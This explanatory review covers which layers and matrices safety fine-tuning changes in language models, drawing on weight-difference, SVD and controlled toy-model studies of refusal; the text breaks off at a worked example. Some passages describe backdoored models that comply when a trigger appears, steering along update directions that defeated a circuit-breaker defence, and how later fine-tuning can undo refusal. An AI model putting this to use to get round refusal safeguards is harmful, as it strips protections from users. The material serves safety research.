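# Which Layers and Modules Carry the Changes Made by Safety Fine-Tuning

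## What safety fine-tuning changes, and four ways to locate the change

Safety fine-tuning teaches a pretrained language model to refuse harmful requests and to prefer harmless answers. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides training into three stages: pretraining, instruction fine-tuning and safety fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns language, facts and skills from a very large body of text. Instruction fine-tuning then teaches it to carry out requests, and safety fine-tuning brings its answers into line with what people prefer. Developers need the last stage because a model that follows any instruction it can will also follow harmful ones.

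Pretraining produces the base model, and instruction and safety training turn it into the aligned model. The two share an architecture and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The effects of instruction and safety training must therefore come from those differences, and researchers can look for which parts of the network are responsible. A developer who knew which layers carry refusal behavior might protect them when customers train the model further. But a change confined to a few weights might be easy to undo.

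### Inside a transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

Studies of where behaviour sits in a transformer commonly use the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave of this stack. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) module. A module takes its input from the stream through one or more matrices, computes something, and adds its output back. The stream itself computes nothing: at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the modules have added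 so far. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write one layer as two steps, where z is the stream and Norm rescales it:

z′ = z + Attn(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

Every module adds its output to the same stream, and that output stays there unless a later module cancels it. A module in layer 5 can therefore directly affect one in layer 25.

The attention module moves information between token positions. It has several heads working in parallel, and four matrices, called the attention projections, define what they do. The query and key matrices (Q and K) each produce a vector at every position. How well the query at one position matches the keys at that position and earlier ones determines how much the head draws on each of them. The value matrix (V) extracts the content to be moved, the head takes a weighted sum of that content, and the output matrix (O) projects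 the sum back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observed that selecting tokens and copying content from them are separable operations. This helps locate a change, because an update to Q or K alters which tokens a head draws on, while an update to V or O alters what it copies from them.

The MLP module works on each position separately. Most current models use a form called SwiGLU, which Shazeer introduced in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). It has three matrices, gate, up and down, and *Prox* (2026) gives its computation as

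MLP(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth function that nearly silences strongly negative inputs. Each entry of the intermediate vector is a neuron. The gate and up matrices read the stream and set how active the neuron is; one row of the down matrix holds the vector that the neuron then adds to the stream, in proportion to its activity.

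*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 32 attention heads per layer. Each layer has seven matrices, so fine-tuning could change 224 matrices in total, not counting the embeddings and normalisation weights. Each of the four attention matrices in a layer has about 16.8 million entries.

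### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Pretraining sets all of these weights, starting from random values. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a stretch of text, and the training algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained this way on 5.93 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of more selective material, and then on 50 billion that included long documents. Its developers put instructions and worked reasoning into the selective material to prepare the model for later training. A "base" model may therefore have trained on more than raw text, which matters when interpreting safety-relevant features found in one.

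Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of objective on different text. Each example pairs a request with a good answer, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. In safety training, the good answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and ordinary help if it is harmless. The data need both kinds of request because a model can score perfectly on harmful requests alone by refusing everything. In this plain form, SFT gives the model no examples of answers to avoid.

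Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs: two answers to the same request, with a label for the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older method, developers fit a separate reward model to people's preferences and then train the language model towards answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the difference as one of directness: DPO applies the preference data to the language model itself and skips the reward model. The loss for one pair is

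L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the request, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model after SFT. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

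When training starts from the reference copy, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻ more strongly than the reference does. Each step raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. Rafailov and colleagues show that the step is larger for pairs the model still ranks wrongly, judged relative to the reference. Pairs ranked correctly by a wide margin hardly change the weights.

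Jain and colleagues treat safety fine-tuning as a separate stage, but a released model may instead have safety data mixed into its general fine-tuning. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, three safety datasets supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts in the SFT mixture (about 5%) and 26,671 of the 259,922 in the DPO mixture (about 10%). The rest covers chat, mathematics, code, science, tool use and other areas. The model then goes through reinforcement learning on general chat, mathematics and code. The developers started SFT from a checkpoint already trained to reason at length, rather than from the base model, because this gave better results.

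### The weight update and LoRA

The weight update, written ΔW, is the weights after a stage of fine-tuning minus the weights before it. One can compute it for a whole model, a layer or a single matrix. The difference between a base model and its final aligned version is the sum of the updates from each stage.

For most released models, only that sum is available. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares ten matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and warns that such a comparison is not a controlled intervention because the tuned checkpoint may combine SFT, preference optimisation, filtering and undocumented steps. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage, so one can compute ΔW separately for SFT and DPO. Even then, the SFT update of a model like Olmo 3 Instruct combines the effects of the safety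 examples and twenty times as many other examples.

Ordinary fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory, keeps the original matrix W fixed and learns a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with r far smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the addition. B starts at zero, so W′ equals W when training begins. The product BA has rank at most r, so it responds to at most r independent directions of the input and produces at most r independent directions of output. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1/256 as many.

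LoRA is useful here because the experimenter chooses which matrices receive an addition, and all other weights stay fixed. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the MLP modules, for simplicity and parameter efficiency. The experimenter also sets the low rank in advance, so an adapter that produces refusal with r = 8 shows that a rank-8 change can be enough, but it is not evidence that full fine-tuning would have made a change of that rank.

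### Four meanings of "carrying" the change

The claim that a layer "carries" safety training can mean at least four things: that the training changed the layer's weights, that those changes are enough to produce refusal, that the model needs the layer at run time to refuse, or that preserving refusal through later training requires protecting the layer. Even in a model with two weights, some of these can be true while others are false.

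Suppose a model detects harm in a request as a signal of strength 1. Two modules in series multiply the signal, the first by 0.2 and the second by 1, and the model refuses only if the result is at least 1. In the base model the result is 0.2, so the model complies. Safety training raises the first module's multiplier from 0.2 to 1, which brings the result to 1, so the model refuses.

| State of the toy model | First weight | Second weight | Result | Refuses? |
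|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| After safety training | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Aligned model, second module ablated | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Safety training with the first weight frozen | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Later fine-tuning with the first weight frozen | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

#### Where the weights moved

In this example, subtracting the old weights from the new ones locates the update. The first weight changed by 0.8 and the second did not change, so the update is entirely in the first module. The same comparison works on real checkpoints, either matrix by matrix or layer by layer. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares layers across several model families. These comparisons are exact, take little compute, and don't require running the model.

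They don't show why the weights moved there or whether the movement matters. In the toy base model, a small increase in the first weight raises the result five times as much as an equal increase in the second, because the first module's signal is then multiplied by 1 and the second's by 0.2. Training that follows the gradient will therefore change the first module more. (It would also move the second a little, which the example leaves out.) Where weights move thus depends partly on where a small change has a large effect on the result. In a real model, it is also hard to separate safety from everything else in the training mixture. Controlled experiments help with this because the researcher sets the data, so the source of the update is known.

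#### Which moved weights suffice

Copying the trained first weight into the base model makes it refuse. Copying the second changes nothing, because training left that weight unchanged. Weight patching applies this test to a real network by replacing a component's weights with those from another checkpoint. In the toy model, patching agrees with subtraction, but the two methods can disagree. If training had ended with weights of 0.5 and 2, the result would still be 1.0, but copying only the first weight would give 0.5 and copying only the second would give 0.4. Each module would hold part of the change, and neither would be enough on its own.

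Training could have produced the same refusal through a different change. With the first weight frozen at 0.2, it could have set the second to 5, which would put the change entirely in the second module but require a movement of 4 instead of 0.8. Restricted adapters, and safety training with some layers frozen, test such alternatives. Success shows that the chosen modules can hold the behaviour, but ordinary training may have put it elsewhere.

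*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction for stored facts. Researchers often edit a component and treat the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation that they found the right one. That result alone cannot establish that the component was the best place to make the change, or the only place where it was possible.

#### What the behaviour needs when the model runs

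Ablation means removing a component or setting its output to zero. In the aligned toy model, ablating either module reduces the result to 0, so refusal disappears. By this measure, the two modules matter equally, even though the weight difference is entirely in the first and safety training never changed the second. Both findings are correct because the second module was already passing the signal along before safety training, and refusal came to depend on it.

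Sun and colleagues argue more generally that a module can look critical during a run because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier modules, even though its own weights hold little of the new capability. The same limit applies to activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another, and to tests that remove a refusal direction from the residual stream.

Unlike the toy, a transformer has a residual stream that runs past every module, so zeroing a module removes only what that module adds. If two modules each add enough to trigger refusal, the model still refuses when either one is ablated, and someone who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. A module may therefore contribute to refusal even if the model still refuses when that module alone is ablated.

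#### What must stay protected

Suppose the aligned toy model is fine-tuned on a new task with the first weight frozen at 1, because the safety change lies there. Training can still lower the second weight. When that weight reaches 0.2, the result returns to its old value and the model stops refusing, even though the safety update is unchanged.

Freezing both modules would preserve refusal in the two-weight model. In a transformer it might not be enough, because any later module can add a vector that cancels the frozen modules' output, and any earlier module can weaken the harm signal they receive. Weight comparison, patching and ablation can suggest which layers to freeze, but only an experiment that freezes those layers, continues training and then measures refusal can show how much protection this gives.

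Weight repair, which restores or corrects weights after later training has damaged refusal, needs the same care. When the second weight has dropped to 0.2, either returning it to 1 or raising the first weight to 5 makes the toy model refuse again. A successful repair therefore shows where refusal can be restored, which may not be where the damage happened.

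## Measuring the weight difference before and after training

Researchers usually reduce the billions of numbers in a modern model's weight update, ΔW, to a few measures per matrix or layer. These measures require only the checkpoints from before and after training, so they are available for many more models than any other kind of evidence about where training has its effect. They are also easy to misread, and some studies appear to contradict each other because they define change differently.

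### Size, direction and rank

The relative change of a matrix is ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A relative change of 0.045 means that the update is 4.5% as long as the matrix when both are treated as vectors.

Cosine similarity compares the direction of the old matrix W with that of the new one W′:

cos(W, W′) = ⟨W, W′⟩ / (‖W‖ ‖W′‖)

The product ⟨W, W′⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 when W′ is W times a positive number, and close to 0 when the two matrices are large and unrelated.

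For small updates at right angles to the original matrix, the cosine between the old and new matrices falls short of 1 by about half the square of the relative change. For example, if the original matrix has length 1 and the update has length 0.045, the new matrix has length √(1 + 0.045²) ≈ 1.001 by Pythagoras, and the cosine is 1/1.001, or about 0.999. A cosine this close to 1 can therefore make an update 4.5% as long as the original matrix look negligible.

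Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into separate routes from input to output:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The matrix takes the component of its input along v₁, multiplies it by the singular value σ₁ and outputs the result along u₁. The other terms work the same way and are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. The vectors v are at right angles to one another, and so are the vectors u. One can decompose either W itself or the update ΔW, which isolates what training changed.

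The rank of a matrix is the number of non-zero singular values, however small. Stable rank also accounts for their size. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. With singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, the rank is 4 but the stable rank is 12/9, or 1.33, because one direction dominates. An update can have nearly full rank even when a few directions account for much of its size. For example, full safety training gives updates with a stable rank of only about 40 to 100.

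### Eight pairs of base and instruct models

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* applies the first two measures to eight pairs of base and instruct models. None of the 291 tensors (separately stored matrices or vectors) in Llama-3.1-8B is identical in the two versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 2 of 339 are identical, both small bias vectors. However, the average cosine over the tensors in each layer is at least 0.99 in every pair.

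| Model | Layers | Cosine, range over layers | Mean relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 0.999+ | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 0.999+ | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.999+ | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.999+ | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.998 | 0.045 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.991–0.995 | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.156 |

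The relative change varies 26-fold between models that all learned to follow instructions. It also varies between releases of the same family, from 0.140 for Mistral-7B-v0.1 to 0.006 for v0.3. Model size, data and training method all differ across these pairs, so the study doesn't show which of them is responsible. It does suggest that the size of an update reflects the developer's training recipe more than how much safer the model became.

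Small updates can still change a model's responses a great deal. The study put the base model's layers back into the instruct version of Mistral-7B, keeping only the embeddings and other outer parts from the instruct version. The model's score on MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) hardly moved, from 61.1% to 61.5%. Its free-form answers stayed coherent, but they read like a base model continuing a text. A relative change of 0.006 apparently accounted for much of the difference in how the model responds, though the evidence is thin because the comparison of free-form answers used only 12 prompts.

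The study also finds no single depth profile. Mistral and Qwen changed fairly evenly from layer to layer. In Gemma-2-2B, relative change peaks in layers 5 to 14 and is smallest near the output, whereas by the cosine measure the difference appears to grow with depth. The two measures are closely linked, so these profiles are hard to reconcile, and neither is a good basis for deciding which Gemma layers matter. Layers with larger gradients had not changed more (the correlation was −0.12), but the study used the base model's gradients on ordinary English text, and gradients on the instruction data might have looked different.

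#### What happens between the two checkpoints

Distance alone doesn't show whether two sets of weights work the same way. Randomly reordering the neurons of an MLP module doesn't change its output if the rows and columns of its matrices are reordered to match. But in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reordering cut the cosine with the instruct version from about 1.000 to 0.002. The high cosines in the table therefore mean that post-training left each neuron in its place, so subtracting one checkpoint from the other is meaningful.

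To test the relationship more directly, the study moved one layer at a time from its instruct weights to its base weights in ten equal steps, kept the other layers at their instruct values, and measured how well the model predicted Wikipedia text. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss never rose by more than 0.0062 nats per token (nats are the units of loss calculated with natural logarithms). Moving all layers together produced no loss barrier either. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, where moving the last layer alone raised the loss by 2.76 nats and moving the first alone raised it by about 0.15, while moving most of the layers between them caused no rise.

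Ordinary post-training leaves a model's weights close to the base, but heavy continued pretraining moves them much further. Qwen's Coder and Math models start from the same base weights as the instruct models but then train on large specialised corpora. Their layers have average cosine similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75 with the base model, and moving a single layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Coder model towards the base raised the loss by up to 9.09 nats.

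That closeness makes it plausible that instruct models reuse much of what they learned in pretraining. But the test measured only text prediction, so it is weak evidence about refusal. A model halfway between the base and instruct models could predict Wikipedia text well and still comply with every harmful request.

### Why most weights can stay the same in a matrix that changed

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, which they took to include DPO, and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of individual weights had not changed. The figure was 81.4% for the DPO stage of Tulu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

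These findings are compatible with a change in every tensor, because a tensor counts as changed if even one entry differs. If 81.4% of the entries in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix stay the same, about 3 million still change. Mukherjee and colleagues found the unchanged weights spread fairly evenly over nearly all layers and matrices, with normalisation weights as the main exception. The DPO updates were also nearly full rank, averaging 99.8% of the maximum, so the changes were not confined to a few directions. An instruct model's difference from its base usually also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, which changes most weights on its own.

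Training only the changed weights was also enough to reproduce the result of the full run. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with every other weight frozen, and 94.0% of the resulting weights matched those from the full run to within 0.00001. All of them matched to within 0.0001. However, the full run has to be finished first to know which weights to train, and the test tasks covered reasoning and mathematics but not refusal.

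#### Rounding hides small updates

Much of the apparent lack of change in the weights comes from how computers store them. Models commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. If an update is smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight, rounding to the nearest value removes it. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% keep the same bfloat16 value.

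For example, a weight of 0.02 needs an update of about 0.00008 to guarantee a change in its stored value. At the learning rate they used, 0.000003, a typical step is about 26 times too small. Training software normally keeps a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, where these small steps add up and may eventually be large enough to change the bfloat16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compares both copies during reinforcement learning of a 30-billion-parameter model and finds that the updates are sparse in bfloat16 but not in the 32-bit copy.

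The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. But bfloat16 values lie closer together near zero, so a weight of 0.0005 can move by two available values and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recounted with a tolerance that scales with the weight. It studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem, supplies the reward. This training still left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%), though the share in recent models was lower than Mukherjee and colleagues had reported. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the share of unchanged weights fell sharply.

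The kind of training data probably also affects how many weights change. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' comparisons, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged. DPO without earlier supervised training on similar data left only about 7% unchanged. Safety training could therefore produce sparse or dense weight changes depending on the learning rate and whether the model wrote the refusals it is trained on, even if the resulting models refuse equally well.

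The most awkward finding for locating safety training is that different training runs from the same model visibly change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that began from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, for any two runs, about 55% to 60% of the weights that either changed were changed by both, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns, and these stripes recurred across runs. Part of any map of changed weights thus reflects the starting model and would look similar whatever the training taught. These runs taught mainly mathematics and code, so nobody can yet say how strongly this holds for refusal.

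### Singular values before and after post-training

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) examines what kind of change post-training makes to a matrix by decomposing the weights of base models and of versions trained either to follow instructions or to imitate long chains of reasoning. Post-training multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor throughout the model and rotated each matrix's input and output singular vectors together. Two base models with the same architecture but different pretraining data showed no such pattern. The attention output matrix was a partial exception, because its factors in the reasoning models were larger than those of the other matrices.

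Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, studied 12 post-training sequences that included supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. They compared each matrix's ordered singular values before and after training and found a cosine similarity above 0.9999 at every stage. This fits He and Cao's result, since cosine similarity ignores a common scaling factor.

To find out which part of the update matters for behaviour, Qi and colleagues rewrote each ΔW in terms of the base matrix's own singular vectors:

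P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀

The columns of U₀ are the base matrix's output directions, and the columns of V₀ are the input directions paired with them. A diagonal entry of P strengthens or weakens the existing connection within a pair, while an off-diagonal entry connects the input direction of one pair to the output direction of another. If the matrix isn't square, the update can also have a part outside these directions, which makes the matrix respond to inputs that previously had no effect on its output or write in output directions it didn't use before.

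They then added chosen parts of the update back to the base model and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. When they left out the diagonal part for 25 training stages that had brought a clear gain, 24 of the resulting models scored within 4.3 points of their fully trained versions. The exception, a small model trained to imitate a far larger reasoning model, lost 20.3 points and often kept revising its reasoning without reaching an answer.

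This evidence is weaker than it looks from the count of 24. In most stages the diagonal part held about 1% or less of the update's squared size, and removing a random part of the same size also made little difference. Only two stages had enough in the diagonal for a meaningful comparison. One was the exception just described. In the other, the diagonal did matter less, since removing it caused a drop of 4.3 points and removing a random part of the same size caused a drop of 15.2.

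Zhu and colleagues find a sharper divide between training methods. In their measurements, supervised fine-tuning distorts the singular values and rotates the leading directions more, while reinforcement learning mostly avoids those directions. Qi and colleagues find no such clean split, but they do find a large difference in the size of the updates. A reinforcement-learning stage adds an update only 0.004 to 0.17 times as long as the combined update from both stages.

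The decomposition can't establish that post-training reuses pretrained features. He and Cao lean towards that view, as do Qi and colleagues, and they may be right. But the singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix span every possible input and output direction, so any update to the matrix can be written as a combination of pretrained directions, even if it builds an entirely new computation. Finding out whether the base model already had a usable signal for harmful requests requires studying its activations and behaviour.

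### Reading behaviour from the leading directions of ΔW

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) decomposes the update itself to find its strongest directions, using a method called WeightWatch. In each layer, two matrices write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the MLP down matrix. WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest output directions of ΔW for each matrix, or 40 per layer, and needs no training data to find them. While the model runs, WeightWatch records how closely the model's activations align with each direction and flags an input if its alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

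The method worked well on models with a planted backdoor, which refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger appears in the prompt. In most setups it flagged 93% to 100% of the answers that followed a trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In one model, the twelfth-strongest direction of a single matrix in layer 4 separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful.

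Zhong and Raghunathan also intervened on these directions. One of their test models had circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model so that harmful content disrupts its internal state. Steering this model along directions from ΔW and changing the prompt raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 82.08%. Much of the defence evidently depended on a few directions that anyone with both checkpoints could compute.

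Even when the strongest directions of an update control a behaviour, most of the update's size can lie in other directions. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* tried to compress the updates of three Qwen2.5 models by keeping only the strongest directions. To come within 5% of ΔW, it needed so many directions that storing them took more space than the original layer in 87 of 88 cases.

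For ordinary instruct models, the leading directions of the weight difference mostly concern matters other than safety. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had a language model describe what the most extreme examples for each direction had in common. The word "refusal" appeared in 1.6% of the descriptions for OLMo, 5.4% for Qwen and 5.5% for Llama, while "multilingual" appeared in 47% to 67%. Counting keywords in machine-written descriptions is a crude measure, and a topic's share of the directions does not match its share of the training data. About 2% to 4% of the sampled OLMo training examples were political, but no direction was labeled political. The counts are still a rough indication that refusal plays a small part in the difference between an instruct model and its base.

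### Comparing checkpoints before and after safety training alone

The remedy is to compare two checkpoints that differ only in safety training. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) say of their own experiments on code that the difference between two checkpoints has a clear meaning only if they share a starting point and differ in one controlled factor. They trained models from the same checkpoint on the same programming problems and varied only how strictly the reward tested for efficient programs. As they moved the weights along the resulting difference, gradually fewer programs ran too slowly and more gave wrong answers. An instruct model and its base model share a starting point but differ in more than one factor.

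Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, come much closer to a safety-only comparison. Their method, PreSafe, teaches reasoning models to decide whether to refuse before they start to reason. It uses a training set of about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. In addition to ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and helpful answers, PreSafe attaches a small linear classifier to the model's last layer and trains the model so that the classifier can predict whether to refuse. The researchers discard the classifier after training. In the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, PreSafe cut the success rate of attacks on the WildJailbreak test from 64.4% to 18.8%.

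Chen and colleagues then computed the relative change of each matrix in this model and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and drew heatmaps by layer and type of matrix. The gate and up matrices of the MLP modules changed most, while the down matrix and the four attention matrices were comparatively stable. Deeper layers changed more than early ones. Since the gate and up matrices determine when a neuron is active and the down matrix determines what it outputs, this pattern suggests that training changed which inputs activate existing neurons and left their outputs mostly alone.

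This pattern has other explanations. Chen and colleagues attribute it to PreSafe's extra classifier, whose training signal enters at the last layer. If so, safety training without such a classifier may not produce the same heatmaps. Using LoRA could also contribute. LoRA's matrix B starts at zero and has one row for every output of the matrix it modifies, and gate and up have several times as many outputs as down. An optimiser that moves every entry of B by a similar amount would produce a larger update in gate and up than in down, even if changing them was no more useful for the task. Full fine-tuning on the same data, without the classifier, would help separate these explanations.

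The larger changes in deep layers may not be specific to safety either. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from 12 base models on ten datasets of general instructions, code, mathematics and standard language tasks. None of these was a safety dataset, but the weights still changed more towards the upper layers.

Harada and colleagues found that change in the middle layers predicted improvement better than change in the layers that moved most. They correlated the amount of change at each depth with the gain in benchmark accuracy, and the correlation peaked about 60% of the way through the network, around layer 19 of 32. The internal representations of the training texts also began to differ clearly from the base model's at about that depth. These are correlations across training runs, and the middle layers may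 simply move more when training succeeds for some other reason. Even so, they are a good reason not to assume that the layers that changed most are the most important for refusal.

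## What the weight update computes in controlled experiments

Identifying which weights changed does not show how those changes affect the signals passing through them. Small models trained on artificial tasks are useful for studying this because the researcher also knows what the model could do before fine-tuning.

### Wrappers over intact capabilities

An early experiment tested whether fine-tuning replaces what a model learned in pretraining or adds to it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained a small transformer on several string tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs. In one version, nearly all the counting examples asked for the letter "a". They then fine-tuned the model to count "b" on strings where "b" occurred exactly one more time than "a", so a model could answer correctly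 by counting "a" and adding 1.

The fine-tuned model apparently did this. It did poorly on strings that broke the pattern, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) could still recover the number of a's from its residual stream. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model went back to counting a's and got worse at its new task. They used the term "wrapper" for this small, local change on top of a surviving capability.

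The ability to count a also returned with further training. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on b, the researchers trained the models to count a again. Models whose pretraining data included plenty of both letters did well within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models whose pretraining data rarely included b, where the evidence for a wrapper was clearest, took about 3,000. A control model initially trained to count b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a. Relearning in the clearest wrapper case therefore took only about a third fewer steps than learning in the control, although the workshop version of the study, *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*, describes the capability as returning "in a few gradient steps".

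A test on simple English stories gave a similar result. The researchers pretrained models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. Two of the fine-tuned models still put a twist in 12% of their stories, the same share as a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. The researchers then trained all three on stories with twists. After 300 steps, the two fine-tuned models wrote twists in 69% and 81% of stories, against 44% for the control. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up, and all three were between 75% and 81%. The fine-tuned models evidently learned faster at first because fine-tuning had hidden their ability to write twists without removing it.

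Fine-tuning does not always produce a wrapper. The counting data contained a pattern that the model could use as a shortcut. When the researchers broke this pattern in some strings and raised the learning rate, the model learned to count the letter b properly. A wrapper may be enough for refusal, because a model can keep its ability to answer harmful requests and change only when it uses that ability. The counting experiment couldn't test this because it involved no harmful requests.

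### An artificial language with unsafe instructions

Jain and colleagues extended this kind of experiment to harmful requests in their 2024 study of safety fine-tuning. They described an instruction as an operator applied to an operand. In "design a bicycle", "design" is the operator and "bicycle" is the operand. Whether a request is harmful depends on the combination of the two. Designing a bicycle and giving the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is harmful.

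In their artificial language, each input has two operators followed by 15 to 25 text tokens, which serve as the operand. An operator is a fixed substitution that replaces every token with another, and the model has to apply both in turn. A grammar with a tree of rules generates the text, and the branches of this tree are of two kinds. Of the ten operators used in safety training, eight are safe with text from one kind of branch, but only two are safe with text from the other. The model therefore has to consider operator and text together to tell whether an input is safe.

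The model is tiny by current standards, with about three million weights in six layers. It learned the grammar and the operators over 100,000 training steps. Another 10,000 steps of safety training then taught it to keep following safe instructions and to answer unsafe ones with only a repeated "null" token, which stands in for a stock refusal.

Jain and colleagues compared three methods of safety training: supervised training, DPO and unlearning. Unlearning raises the probability of the right answer and directly lowers that of the wrong one, without DPO's comparison to a reference model. With well-chosen settings, all three models obeyed at least 98% of safe instructions and refused at least 99% of unsafe ones. A failure to learn the task therefore can't explain the differences in their weights.

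### Where the update's outputs go, and what triggers it

The researchers looked most closely at the MLP modules of the last two layers, where safe and unsafe inputs differed most. These modules have an older and simpler design than SwiGLU, with one matrix into the neurons and one out. The first matrix turns the 192 numbers of the residual stream into an input for each of 768 neurons.

Such a matrix outputs one value for each of the 768 neurons, but all its outputs lie in a space of at most 192 dimensions. The directions at right angles to that space form the matrix's left null space. Jain and colleagues found that, for all three methods, the main output directions of the safety update ΔW lay mostly in the left null space of the matrix before safety training.

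The shape of the matrix makes a high value likely anyway. At least 576 of the 768 dimensions belong to the left null space, so a random direction would have about 87% of its length there (the square root of 576/768). The comparison with a control model is better evidence. The researchers trained this model further on ordinary instructions without refusals, and its update lay much less in the left null space than the safety updates did.

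They found the same pattern in the second matrix, which has 768 inputs and only 192 outputs. Shape alone can't explain this, since a full-rank matrix of this shape has no left null space. The researchers could still measure the pattern because they counted only the strongest directions, which together hold 99% of the squared singular values, as within the matrix's reach. The directions it "could not produce" therefore include ones it produced weakly.

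ΔW also responds selectively to unsafe inputs. The researchers scaled safe and unsafe inputs to the same length, then measured how strongly they aligned with the input vector v of each of ΔW's singular directions. Unsafe inputs aligned strongly with the first few vectors, while the response to safe inputs was close to zero. This difference was larger for DPO than for supervised training.

### A worked example with one direction

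The smallest update with both properties has rank one:

ΔW = σuvᵀ

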